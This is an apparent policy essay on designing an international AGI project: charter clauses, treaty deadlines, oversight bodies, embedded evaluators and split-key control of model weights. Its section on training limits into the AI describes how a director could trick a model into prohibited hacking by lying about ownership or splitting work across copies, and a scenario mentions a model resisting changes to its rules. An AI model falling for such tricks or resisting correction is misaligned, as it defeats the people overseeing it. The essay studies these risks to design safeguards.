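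The German court couldn't give orders to the ECB, but it told Germany's central bank, which carried out part of the purchases, to stop after three months unless the ECB showed that the program was proportionate. The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament said it was satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany over the ruling in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government promised to respect the authority of EU law.

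The ruling led the ECB to give an explanation it hadn't given before, which is a modest success. It worked because the ECB needed a German institution to carry out its policy. Judges in New Zealand could order their government to stop cooperating with an AGI project, but the project could continue if it didn't need anything from New Zealand.

If this remedy were widely used, the project would again face contradictory orders from nine countries' courts, some of which might not be independent. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the governing party had filled with its allies, rejected parts of the EU treaties in 2021. American courts would matter most to an AGI project because they could order American officials and companies to stop work on half of its machines. A shared tribunal with the final say would be fairer to the smaller members, though the German court overruled the EU's highest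 court once despite accepting its final say in most cases.

### Two purpose clauses

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought gives the project two aims, to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit and to prevent destructive or destabilizing uses of AI. A charter might turn this into a broad clause:

> The Organization shall develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity and shall prevent destructive uses of AI.

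A narrow alternative could borrow from Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). Its main task was to provide satellite capacity for international public telecommunications. Intelsat could also offer "specialized" services, such as weather observation or navigation, but not for military purposes. A meeting of all member states, with one vote each, had to authorize these services, and where they required extra spending it had to do so before Intelsat began buying equipment. A similar clause for AGI might run as follows:

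> The Organization shall train, test and operate AI systems in the data centers listed in Annex A, and supply them for civilian use. It may defend its own computers. It shall not enter, alter or disable another party's computer without the owner's written consent. Three quarters of the member states, with one vote each, may authorize a further civilian activity before the Organization spends money on it. The Organization has no other powers, and no one shall imply any.

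| Act | Broad clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an AI service to a hospital | Allowed | Allowed |
| Removing intruders from a member's power grid | Probably allowed | Allowed if the grid's owner agrees in writing |
| Disabling an outsider's data center | Arguable | Forbidden |

Both clauses seem easy to apply to the sale of services, except when the customer is an army. The broad clause doesn't mention armies, and the narrow one excludes military use, which is a hard rule to apply to a general-purpose technology. Intelsat's ban covered only specialized services, so soldiers could still use ordinary telephone channels. According to Forethought, the US Department of Defense wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages. A defense ministry could likewise buy the same AI assistant as a hospital and use it to plan a military campaign.

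In the cyber defense case, suppose criminals have broken into the control system of a Canadian power company. With the company's consent, the project could use its AI to find and remove them under either clause. But the attackers might be working through a hijacked server in Brazil, and the quickest way to stop them could be to break into that server. The broad clause would support this as preventing a destructive use of AI, at least if the criminals were using AI. Under the narrow clause, the project would first have to find the server's owner, which could take longer than the attack.

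The data center is the hardest case. Suppose a company in a non-member state is training a model above the project's cap. Under the broad clause, the project's lawyers would argue that uncontrolled training could lead to destructive uses, and that disabling the machines was essential to the project's duties. The presumption in *Certain Expenses* would help them. The WHO made a similar argument, that preventing nuclear war was the only way to deal with its effects on health. The judges replied that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its listed functions. But MacAskill's wording makes prevention a purpose in itself, so the same reply would be weaker here.

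An act within an organization's powers can still be illegal. Member states can't use a treaty among themselves to give their project the right to sabotage property in a country that never signed it. Such sabotage would violate that country's rights whichever clause the charter contained, but the project's own members could challenge it as ultra vires only under the narrow clause.

The narrow clause would be dangerous if an out-of-control AI were running in that data center and only the project could stop it in time. Founders could add an emergency power that applied when the country concerned asked for help or the UN Security Council authorized the operation. That power would not cover some emergencies, such as one in which the country denied there was a problem and an ally vetoed action. Member governments could still act with their own forces and take responsibility for it themselves.

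### Expiry dates

Founders who can't foresee what powers the project will need can also limit how long it keeps the powers they grant. Forethought favors a time-bound first charter because designing good institutions for a world with AGI is very hard, and people should be able to do it better after more thought and with AI's help. That help might not be impartial if it came from the project's own systems.

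| Agreement | Deadline | If members did nothing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community | 50 years after it began in 1952 | The treaty ended | It ended on time in 2002 |
| Intelsat's interim terms | New terms by January 1970 | The old terms continued | New terms took effect in February 1973 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | A decision after 25 years, in 1995 | Unclear | Members extended it indefinitely |
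| MacAskill's draft treaty | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first | The draft doesn't specify | – |

The Coal and Steel Community was the forerunner of the European Union. Six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority so that neither France nor West Germany, both members, could secretly prepare for another war. Its treaty expired on schedule with very little argument, and the common institutions continued. By then other European treaties covered most of its work, and the European Commission had been running it since 1967. Its remaining assets went into a research fund.

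The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and obliges the five recognized nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Some countries without nuclear weapons wanted to extend it only for fixed periods, so that they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the countries without nuclear weapons got regular reviews, a list of disarmament goals, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Their bargaining power was greatest just before the 1995 decision, and they gave it up for promises they couldn't enforce. Thirty years later, the zone still didn't exist.

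Intelsat is the closest parallel to MacAskill's plan. The UK Foreign Office's text of the 1964 agreement required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969. The committee could recommend making the interim terms permanent. Members were to "seek to ensure" that new terms took effect a year later, but the interim agreement stayed in force until the new terms did, so delay favored the United States.

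The talks took much longer than planned. Forethought's history describes a first conference in early 1969, three meetings of a preparatory committee, and a second conference in 1970. Japan and Australia then proposed a compromise, and a working group spent the rest of that year turning it into a draft. Governments agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late.

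In the final text, the United States, the largest member, lost the power to veto important decisions alone, which it would keep under MacAskill's plan. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* capped any one governor's vote at 40% and shared the excess equally among the rest of the board. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to block the second. On a board of about twenty, that wasn't hard to get.

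The American company COMSAT also lost the management of the system, but only gradually, as its contract ran for six more years, until 1979. During that time, an international secretary general could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part or supervise the company. Six years was a reasonable time to hand over a satellite network, but an AI developer that stayed in charge for six years after the members had voted to replace it would probably train several generations of models.

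Intelsat's exclusive position weakened too. The interim terms had ruled out separate regional satellite systems, but the permanent terms let members set up such systems after consulting Intelsat, whose findings were only recommendations. Members of an AGI project could similarly use a renegotiation to relax the project's exclusive mandate.

Intelsat's deadline worked even though there was no penalty for missing it, because the strongest member expected its technical lead to shrink and had fairly little to gain by holding out for long. An AGI project's largest funder might not be in that position.

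### MacAskill's deadline

Having two dates is sensible. If AGI arrived in 2030, members would have until 2035 to agree on permanent terms, and if it never arrived they would have until 2045. The fixed date limits how much the project could gain by denying that it had built AGI. Forethought's draft treaty also requires AGI to be cheaper than people at any level of expertise, so a project that wanted more time could point to a few expert jobs that people still did more cheaply. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. The draft doesn't explain who appoints the committee, but on a plain reading a simple majority could, which means the United States could.

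Five years could also be too long. If the project's training compute kept quadrupling every year, it would grow about a thousandfold between AGI and the deadline. At the rate estimated earlier, everyone still under a fixed cap would fall another 45 to 50 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The members would then be negotiating with the project when they had the least power over it. A deadline one year after AGI, or before AGI, would leave them in a stronger position, but they would know less about what they were governing.

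The lack of a default for what happens if members can't agree on new terms by the deadline matters even more. If the interim terms simply continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its 52% by voting against every replacement, since treaty changes need two thirds. If the project dissolved, the United States would be left with half the data centers and probably the main contractors, so the other members would fear dissolution more. A freeze would be more even-handed. The project could keep serving hospitals and other existing customers after the deadline, but it couldn't train a stronger model until members agreed on new terms. That would put pressure to agree on every member that wanted stronger models, but not on one that was happy with the models it already had.

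### Training the limits into the AI

These limits work only if someone can enforce them. Today a group of governments could cut off a project's money, chips or electricity. If the project gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could ignore a court ruling or the expiry of its treaty, and its members could not make it comply. Forethought lists enforcement against a member with such an advantage as an open question.

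Members could write the charter's limits into the constitution of the AI systems that would do the project's work, alongside MacAskill's ban on loyalty to any one country or person. Engineers would turn each limit into a written rule, generate thousands of situations in which someone asks the system to break it, and reward the system for refusing. Testers from several countries would then try to get around the rule before the board approved a release. A system trained this way would refuse to start a prohibited operation, whereas a court rules on an operation only after it has begun, often years later.

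The choice of purpose clause matters more if an AI has to apply it. A model can learn fairly clearly what it means not to disable a computer without its owner's consent. But a model told to benefit all humanity and prevent destruction might conclude that it should disable a data center, and could do so before any person had considered the decision.

Narrow rules are also easier to test, but people could still deceive the model. A director could tell it that the data center belonged to the project, or that the whole operation was a simulation. He could also divide the job among many copies, asking one to map the network, another to find a flaw in its software and a third to write the code. Each task might look like ordinary security work. The model would need access to reliable ownership records, and a person or another system would have to examine the combined effect of the copies' tasks.

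Refusals would also have to be very reliable. If a model refused a forbidden order 99% of the time, a director who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one copy to obey. If the first refusal automatically alerted every member state, they would usually catch him before he could try again. Current training is much less dependable than this, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. It also leaves behind versions of each model saved before engineers trained in the refusals, and anyone with enough chips could run them. The project would have to delete these versions or guard them as carefully as the finished systems.

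If it worked, this safeguard might grow stronger as AI took over the engineering. A director who wanted to remove a limit from the next model would need help from the current ones, and they could refuse. But secret loyalties would also pass from one generation of models to the next, and an outsider might find it hard to tell whether a model was protecting the charter or someone it was secretly loyal to.

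### Who may change the rules

Engineers will make mistakes in writing the limits, and circumstances will change, so somebody must be able to amend them. By default the governing board would do this, but a limit that the board can remove by simple majority won't restrain a member that controls the majority. Under MacAskill's draft, a two-thirds vote is enough either to change the limits on the AI's constitution or to amend the treaty, so a coalition large enough to loosen one limit could also lower the threshold for loosening others.

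At the other extreme, founders could make some limits permanent. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or end democratic government. But Germans could still adopt a new constitution, whereas people might have no way to replace a superintelligent system that blocked all changes to its rules. A badly drafted ban could then last as long as the system did. Many safety researchers want AI systems to accept correction, because a system that resists changes to its good rules may also resist changes to its bad ones.

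A compromise would make limits easy to add and hard to remove. Five of the nine founders might be able to add one, while removing it might take eight founders and a year's delay, to give parliaments and the public time to object. The rule for changing these thresholds would have to be at least as strict as the rule for removing a limit. Five founders could still abuse this system by adding a "limit" that stopped the AI systems from serving the other four. The charter could forbid limits that single out a member and let the tribunal strike them down.

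The AI would also have to recognize a genuine amendment. If it accepted any message that appeared to come from the board, a director could forge one. To prevent this, each founder could hold a secret digital key and sign the amendments it supported, and the AI would accept only amendments with enough valid signatures. It could also refuse to help train a stronger model after the expiry date unless the founders had signed a renewal. But a model on an isolated machine can't easily tell the date, so it would need digitally signed time readings, and the founders would have to decide who ran the clock.

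## Inspection panels, ombudsmen, parliamentary assemblies and auditors

A limit in the charter won't restrain a director if nobody outside his office learns that he has broken it. Oversight bodies, which examine an organization's conduct without running it, exist partly to detect such violations. Governments have tried four main types. An inspection panel investigates complaints from people who think the organization harmed them by breaking its own rules. An ombudsman reviews individual cases and recommends what the organization should do. A parliamentary assembly brings together legislators who question the managers, usually in public. An auditor checks the accounts, and sometimes the organization's conduct, without waiting for a complaint.

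| Body | Who may complain | What it may see | What it may order | Who appoints and pays it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a Bank project affects | The Bank's files and staff, and the project site | Nothing | The Bank's board |
| UN sanctions Ombudsperson | Any person or group on one sanctions list | Whatever governments agree to share | Nothing, but advice to remove a name normally takes effect by default | The UN Secretary-General appoints, and the UN pays |
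| Council of Europe and NATO assemblies | Members choose their own subjects | Whatever governments volunteer | Nothing | National parliaments choose the members, and member states pay |
| European Parliament | Any EU resident may petition it | Most of the European Commission's documents | It can dismiss the Commission | Voters elect it, and the EU budget pays |
| UN internal auditors | Staff may report misconduct | The UN's accounts and files | Nothing | The Secretary-General appoints their head with the General Assembly's approval, and the UN pays |

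### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank's board created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after two critical reports that the Panel lists in its history. One was an independent review of the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. The other covered the Bank's lending in general and criticized an "approval culture" in which staff cared more about getting loans approved than about how the projects turned out.

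Under World Bank (2020) rules, each of the Panel's three members serves a single five-year term, and former Bank staff must wait two years before joining. Members can never work for the Bank again, according to Accountability Console's *WB Inspection Panel*. They therefore have no reappointment or later Bank job to lose by writing a harsh report.

The World Bank's management has 21 days to answer a complaint, and the Inspection Panel then has 21 business days to decide whether the complaint is eligible (WordDisk, *World Bank's Inspection Panel*). If the board approves an investigation, the Panel visits the site, interviews people and reports to the board. Management then has up to six months to submit an action plan (Devex, *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel*). The people who made the mistake therefore write the remedy, although the board has to approve it. Since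 April 2016, management has also reported on its progress twice a year (World Bank, *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans*, 2025).

Most complaints to the World Bank's Inspection Panel don't lead to an investigation. Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank* reports that at its 25th anniversary the Panel had received 128 requests and was conducting its 36th investigation, a rate of about 28%. In the early years, the rate was low partly because the board refused several investigations that the Panel had recommended. The number of complaints had reached 186 by May 2026, according to the law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter in Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026).

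Some complaints led the Bank to end its support for a project. The first concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew in 1995. In Uganda, residents complained that workers on a road project had sexually abused girls, and the Bank canceled its funding in 2015. But a borrower can also give up a loan and continue without the Bank. In 2000 the Panel criticized a plan to resettle about 58,000 farmers in western China on land that Tibetan and Mongol herders used. China gave up the loan and said it would pay for the resettlement itself. A powerful member of an AGI project might similarly respond to criticism by moving the disputed work into its own laboratories.

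Bradlow and Hunter, who helped set up the Panel, describe the record of the Bank's complaint bodies as mixed and count the Indian coal plant among the failures. They are now worried because the board is considering merging the Panel with the Bank's other two complaint bodies. A task force has warned that a badly managed merger could make them less independent. Bradlow and Hunter want to keep three members in charge of investigations because one person is easier to pressure. An oversight body in an AGI project would also risk losing its independence if the board it reported to could reorganize it at any time.

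### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets. He couldn't see the evidence against him or ask an independent body to review it.

In September 2008, the EU's highest court annulled the EU's freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets because he had been given no chance to defend himself. The judges left the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU sent him a short summary of its reasons and soon froze his assets again. The court had no power over the UN Security Council, which had ordered the sanctions, but after the ruling European governments might have to choose between their duties to the Council and the decisions of their own judges.

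In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. The first Ombudsperson was Kimberly Prost, the Canadian judge who later lost her credit cards because of American sanctions. At first, any one of the committee's fifteen governments could still block a removal. In 2010 a lower EU court annulled the second freeze on Kadi's assets and found that the new office was no substitute for a court. The Council strengthened the office in 2011, so that when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions now end after 60 days unless all fifteen governments object or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, eleven years after he was added.

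The timing of the reforms suggests that the judgments mattered a lot, though the Council might have made some reforms anyway, since several governments had been asking for fairer procedures for years. The judgments worked because the Council needed European governments to carry out its sanctions, just as a joint project would need its members to enforce the cap on everyone else's training.

By July 2016 the committee had decided 62 cases through the new process and refused 12, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016). The Office also reported that by early 2024 the committee had decided a total of 100, granting 70 and refusing 30. Petitioners won 81% of the first 62 cases but only 53% of the next 38. The office may have become more cautious, or people with strong cases may have applied first. Many of the early listings dated from the rush after September 11, when governments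 added names on weak evidence.

The Ombudsperson can't make a government hand over secret intelligence, and the office covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIL. Most reviews take at least six months, which is tolerable for deciding whether to unfreeze a bank account. A similar office could hear appeals from companies that the joint project had wrongly forbidden to train a model, but it would be much too slow to stop an attack.

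### Parliaments with and without power

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly isn't formally part of NATO, and its resolutions aren't binding. The Council of Europe's assembly has somewhat more influence because it elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights, but it can't compel governments to answer questions or release documents.

In 2005 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, to investigate reports that the CIA was running secret prisons in Europe. He could not summon witnesses, so he relied on flight records and confidential sources, and in 2007 he concluded that Poland and Romania had hosted prisons. Both governments denied it. The European Court of Human Rights used his findings when it ruled against Poland in 2014. An assembly without formal powers can therefore uncover a secret, at least if the secret leaves traces outside the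 organization, as the CIA's flights did in air traffic records. A hidden version of an AI model might leave no trace outside the project's own logs.

The European Parliament began in 1952 as the assembly of the Coal and Steel Community, and from the start it could dismiss the executive by a two-thirds vote. It gained power over the budget in the 1970s, and voters have elected it directly since 1979. But it had never dismissed an executive by December 1998, when Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, gave members of the Parliament documents about fraud and favoritism. The Commission suspended him on half pay.

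That month Parliament refused to approve the Commission's accounts for 1996. In January 1999 a motion to dismiss the Commission, then under Jacques Santer, failed by 293 votes to 232. Many members hesitated to remove all twenty commissioners for the faults of a few. Parliament and the Commission instead agreed to let five independent experts investigate. On March 15 the experts reported that it was becoming difficult to find anyone in the Commission with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". The whole Commission resigned that night because it expected to lose a second vote.

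The Commission resigned about fourteen weeks after van Buitenen's disclosure. Parliament had been able to dismiss the Commission for 47 years, but it needed an insider's documents and a credible investigation to make that threat effective.

### Who reads the audit

Auditors often have the access that legislators lack. From 1996 to 2003, the UN ran a program that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. The UN's internal auditors wrote more than fifty reports on the program and found serious weaknesses in its management. They sent the reports to UN managers. The Security Council, which was supposed to supervise the program, didn't routinely see them. The program's managers also helped decide how much auditing to fund. Investigators led by former US Federal Reserve chair Paul Volcker later found that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments from companies.

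Better reporting wouldn't have stopped all of this, since some governments on the Council already knew about the kickbacks and did little. Still, in December 2004 the General Assembly gave member states the right to read internal audit reports on request.

### Access, reporting lines and defaults

Access to inside information seems to matter more than formal power. The European Parliament could do little with its power to dismiss the European Commission until it had the facts. But access isn't enough if auditors report their findings only to the managers they audit, as happened with the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme.

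The next most important property is what happens if nobody acts. The Inspection Panel and the Ombudsperson can both only make recommendations. The Panel's findings can have little effect if the board is divided, but the Ombudsperson's recommendations take effect even if the sanctions committee is divided. Changing the default in this way gave the Ombudsperson's office real power, though it still can't issue orders.

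Rules on who may complain matter most when the harm is visible. Villagers can see that a dam has flooded their fields, but the public would have no way of knowing that an AGI project had concealed what its newest model can do. Such a project would need overseers who could start inquiries without waiting for a complaint. These lessons rest on a handful of cases, and governments may have created the stronger bodies only where they already wanted reform.

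### A board that can refuse

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts to oversee an AGI project under the US government. An act of Congress would create the board, which would have binding authority over safety and the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors who work there.

The project would need the board's approval at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the new model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or computing power. At each one, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree, so a divided board would stop the project. The board couldn't decide how to use AI strategically, a limit meant to keep the board from becoming a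 center of power itself.

She also wants a separate team to estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, because the people who decide whether to continue might adjust the estimate to suit their decision. A third group, the internal auditors, would check whether the project followed its own safety rules and whether those rules worked.

Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could use a protected dissent channel, which she bases on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to try to resolve the dispute. The employee could send a surrogate to argue the case, stay anonymous, and appeal. In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could have a duty officer halt a training run at once. The employee might have to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team within an hour, and a credible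 warning would reach the board a few hours later.

This kind of speed is realistic. In 1959 the US government set up a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, which within a year cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The design is weaker on appointments. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board roughly as the United States chooses nuclear regulators, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 Trump fired one of the five nuclear commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without alleging misconduct. A joint project could do better by letting several governments each appoint one expert and barring them from removing each other's appointees. It would still have trouble finding qualified people. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic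 risk, and the project itself would hire many of the experts who knew those ideas.

### Evaluators inside today's companies

Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House accord later that month encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that all of this is voluntary, so nobody can enforce the accord if a company changes its mind.

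Anthropic has done more so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun working inside the company. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators start on more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risks from biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

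OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, and the terms are tighter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. If assessors are contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

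Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess OpenAI in a pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and forbids publishing results about models it uses only internally. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI. If that doesn't settle them, Transluce can take them to executives and to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full findings.

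*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A first pilot may reasonably start small, but a company that decides whom evaluators can talk to also controls much of what they are likely to find.

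Employees' willingness to talk may matter as much as the written terms. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. The public can't tell who is right, but one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

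The first substantial results came from Anthropic, though its co-founder Sam McCandlish describes that work as separate from the new program. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outside body with access to a leading developer's data thus publicly contradicted it on an important question.

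METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that readers can't check most of the assessment's reasoning. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The commercial argument would be much weaker for a joint project with an exclusive mandate, though the details could still help illegal projects.

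Nobody has settled who should pay evaluators. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models, and Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI either. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner, for a separate evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. In a joint project, governments could solve this fairly easily by paying the evaluators from a fund that the director doesn't control.

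Companies also face outside pressure that a joint project might escape. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a joint project had immunity, its evaluators might be the only outsiders who could establish what had happened.

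### An evaluator finds a hidden capability

Suppose an evaluator works inside a joint project that nine governments founded. The director has told the board that the newest model is poor at hacking. An engineer then shows the evaluator logs of the same model breaking into well-defended networks. The director had ordered a version that does badly on the tests, and he and four colleagues use the full version.

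Under terms like Apollo's, she might not get to see the logs. If the engineer wasn't on the approved list, she would have to notify the project before they could talk properly, and the director could hear of it the same day. He could then delete the logs or fire the engineer.

If she already had copies, she would want to take them to a board committee. Under Transluce's terms, disagreements go first to a contact inside the company. A similar rule here could alert the director, so the charter should let her go directly to the committee. The committee might take two weeks to check the logs and call an emergency meeting. The board could suspend the director and take away his access, but under MacAskill's draft the United States could block this with its 52% of the votes. She couldn't warn the public in the meantime if the rules banned publishing results about internal models.

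An inspection panel on the World Bank's model would be no use, because only people the project had harmed could complain, and nobody outside it would know there was anything to complain about. Even a valid complaint would take about 410 days to produce an action plan, with about 50 days for the first two deadlines, six months for an investigation and six more for the plan.

Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure would be the fastest, and the board would know that afternoon. But her emergency halt applies to training runs, and this model is already trained. The charter would have to let evaluators suspend the use of finished models too, through a duty officer whom the director couldn't dismiss.

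The table compares these delays with the model's speed, using Forethought's lower guess that an advanced system might do a month of human thinking in a day.

| Procedure | Delay | Thinking each copy could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency halt | 6 hours | About a week |
| Board committee and emergency meeting | 14 days | 14 months |
| World Bank deadlines before an investigation | 50 days | About 4 years |
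| World Bank process up to an action plan | 410 days | About 34 years |

AI development already moves faster than most reviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. METR published its view of the mid-July models on November 5, just over sixteen weeks later, when at least two newer models existed.

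An emergency halt would only gain time, so the rule for ending it matters. If six of the nine founders had to vote to continue the halt, four governments friendly to the director could end it. Requiring six votes to lift the halt would instead let any four founders keep the model switched off until they had seen the logs.

The second rule also lets four governments halt the project for bad reasons, such as a trade dispute. Short halts are much less worrying. If a thousand employees each raised one false alarm every ten years, and each alarm stopped work for an hour, the project would lose about 100 hours a year, or a little over 1% of its running time. For longer halts, the charter could require the governments to publish their reasons and let the tribunal review them within days.

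The director might also accuse the evaluator of mishandling secret information and send her home. OpenAI's dispute with its former employees shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such an accusation. The charter could let the tribunal decide such cases and let the evaluator keep her access until it ruled, with a second evaluator present whenever she used it.

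## Dividing control of the systems among several parties

Under distributed control, no single party can train, run, copy or release the systems alone. A director who wanted to misuse a model would therefore need help from the start, whereas an evaluator who catches misuse still needs somebody to stop it. Founders could split the key that unlocks the model weights among several parties, or put data centers in several countries and give each government a shutdown switch. They could also set up several labs with comparable systems, or limit the project to training base models that many companies adapt and sell.

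MacAskill's main proposal for Forethought includes both a split key and shutdown switches, but his draft treaty mentions neither.

### Splitting the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that any six could decrypt them but five could not. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an annotated edition of his proposal, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. The founders could use it to split the short key and leave the enormous encrypted file in one piece.

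Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line $f(x) = 7 + 3x$. The three people receive its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to $x = 0$ to find the key. One person alone can't, because a line through a single point could have any height at $x = 0$. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that too few shares reveal nothing about the key.

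For six founders out of nine, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to pin down:

$$f(x) = K + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

where $K$ is the key and the other coefficients are random.

If each founder has a 10% chance of going along with a plan to misuse a model, and each decides independently, the chance that six or more agree is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{9-k} \approx 0.000064$$

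or about 6 in 100,000. The rule seldom gets in the way of proper work. If each founder has a 10% chance of refusing a proper request, the four refusals needed to block it occur about 0.8% of the time.

But allied governments don't decide independently. Five of the founders (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and MacAskill chose them partly because they already share secrets. If they always act together, they need only one more key, and the chance of misuse rises to 3.4%, more than 500 times the first figure.

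| Keys needed | Misuse, all independent | Misuse, Five Eyes act together | Proper request blocked, all independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 8 | Under 0.00001% | 0.04% | 23% |

Raising the threshold to seven helps, but it blocks many more proper requests. A better rule would keep the threshold at six and require at least two keys from the four founders outside the Five Eyes. This also cuts the chance of misuse to 0.5% if the Five Eyes act together, but blocks only about 1% of proper requests if everyone decides independently. The project could enforce this rule by locking the file twice, once with a key split among all nine founders and again with a key split among those four.

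No rule of this kind protects against a fear that all the founders share. If a war scare gave each founder a 60% chance of agreeing to something they would normally refuse, six or more would agree 48% of the time.

Giving each founder an encrypted chunk of the weights, instead of a whole copy, makes theft harder because a spy who stole one chunk couldn't use it. Forethought suggested this in reply to a reader of its history of Intelsat, who had objected that a project with many members would struggle to stop the technology from spreading. Forethought added that some spread might even be good, because it would reduce the concentration of power.

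### Weights in use

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Whoever holds the machines may then be able to copy the weights. For example, six founders could unlock a model to serve hospitals, and the host state could keep a copy for its army.

Engineers could also keep an unencrypted copy of the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that training a large model takes many teams, so many people get access to the weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a possible remedy, "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and several parties must approve their release. It concedes that this wouldn't prevent misuse inside the project afterward.

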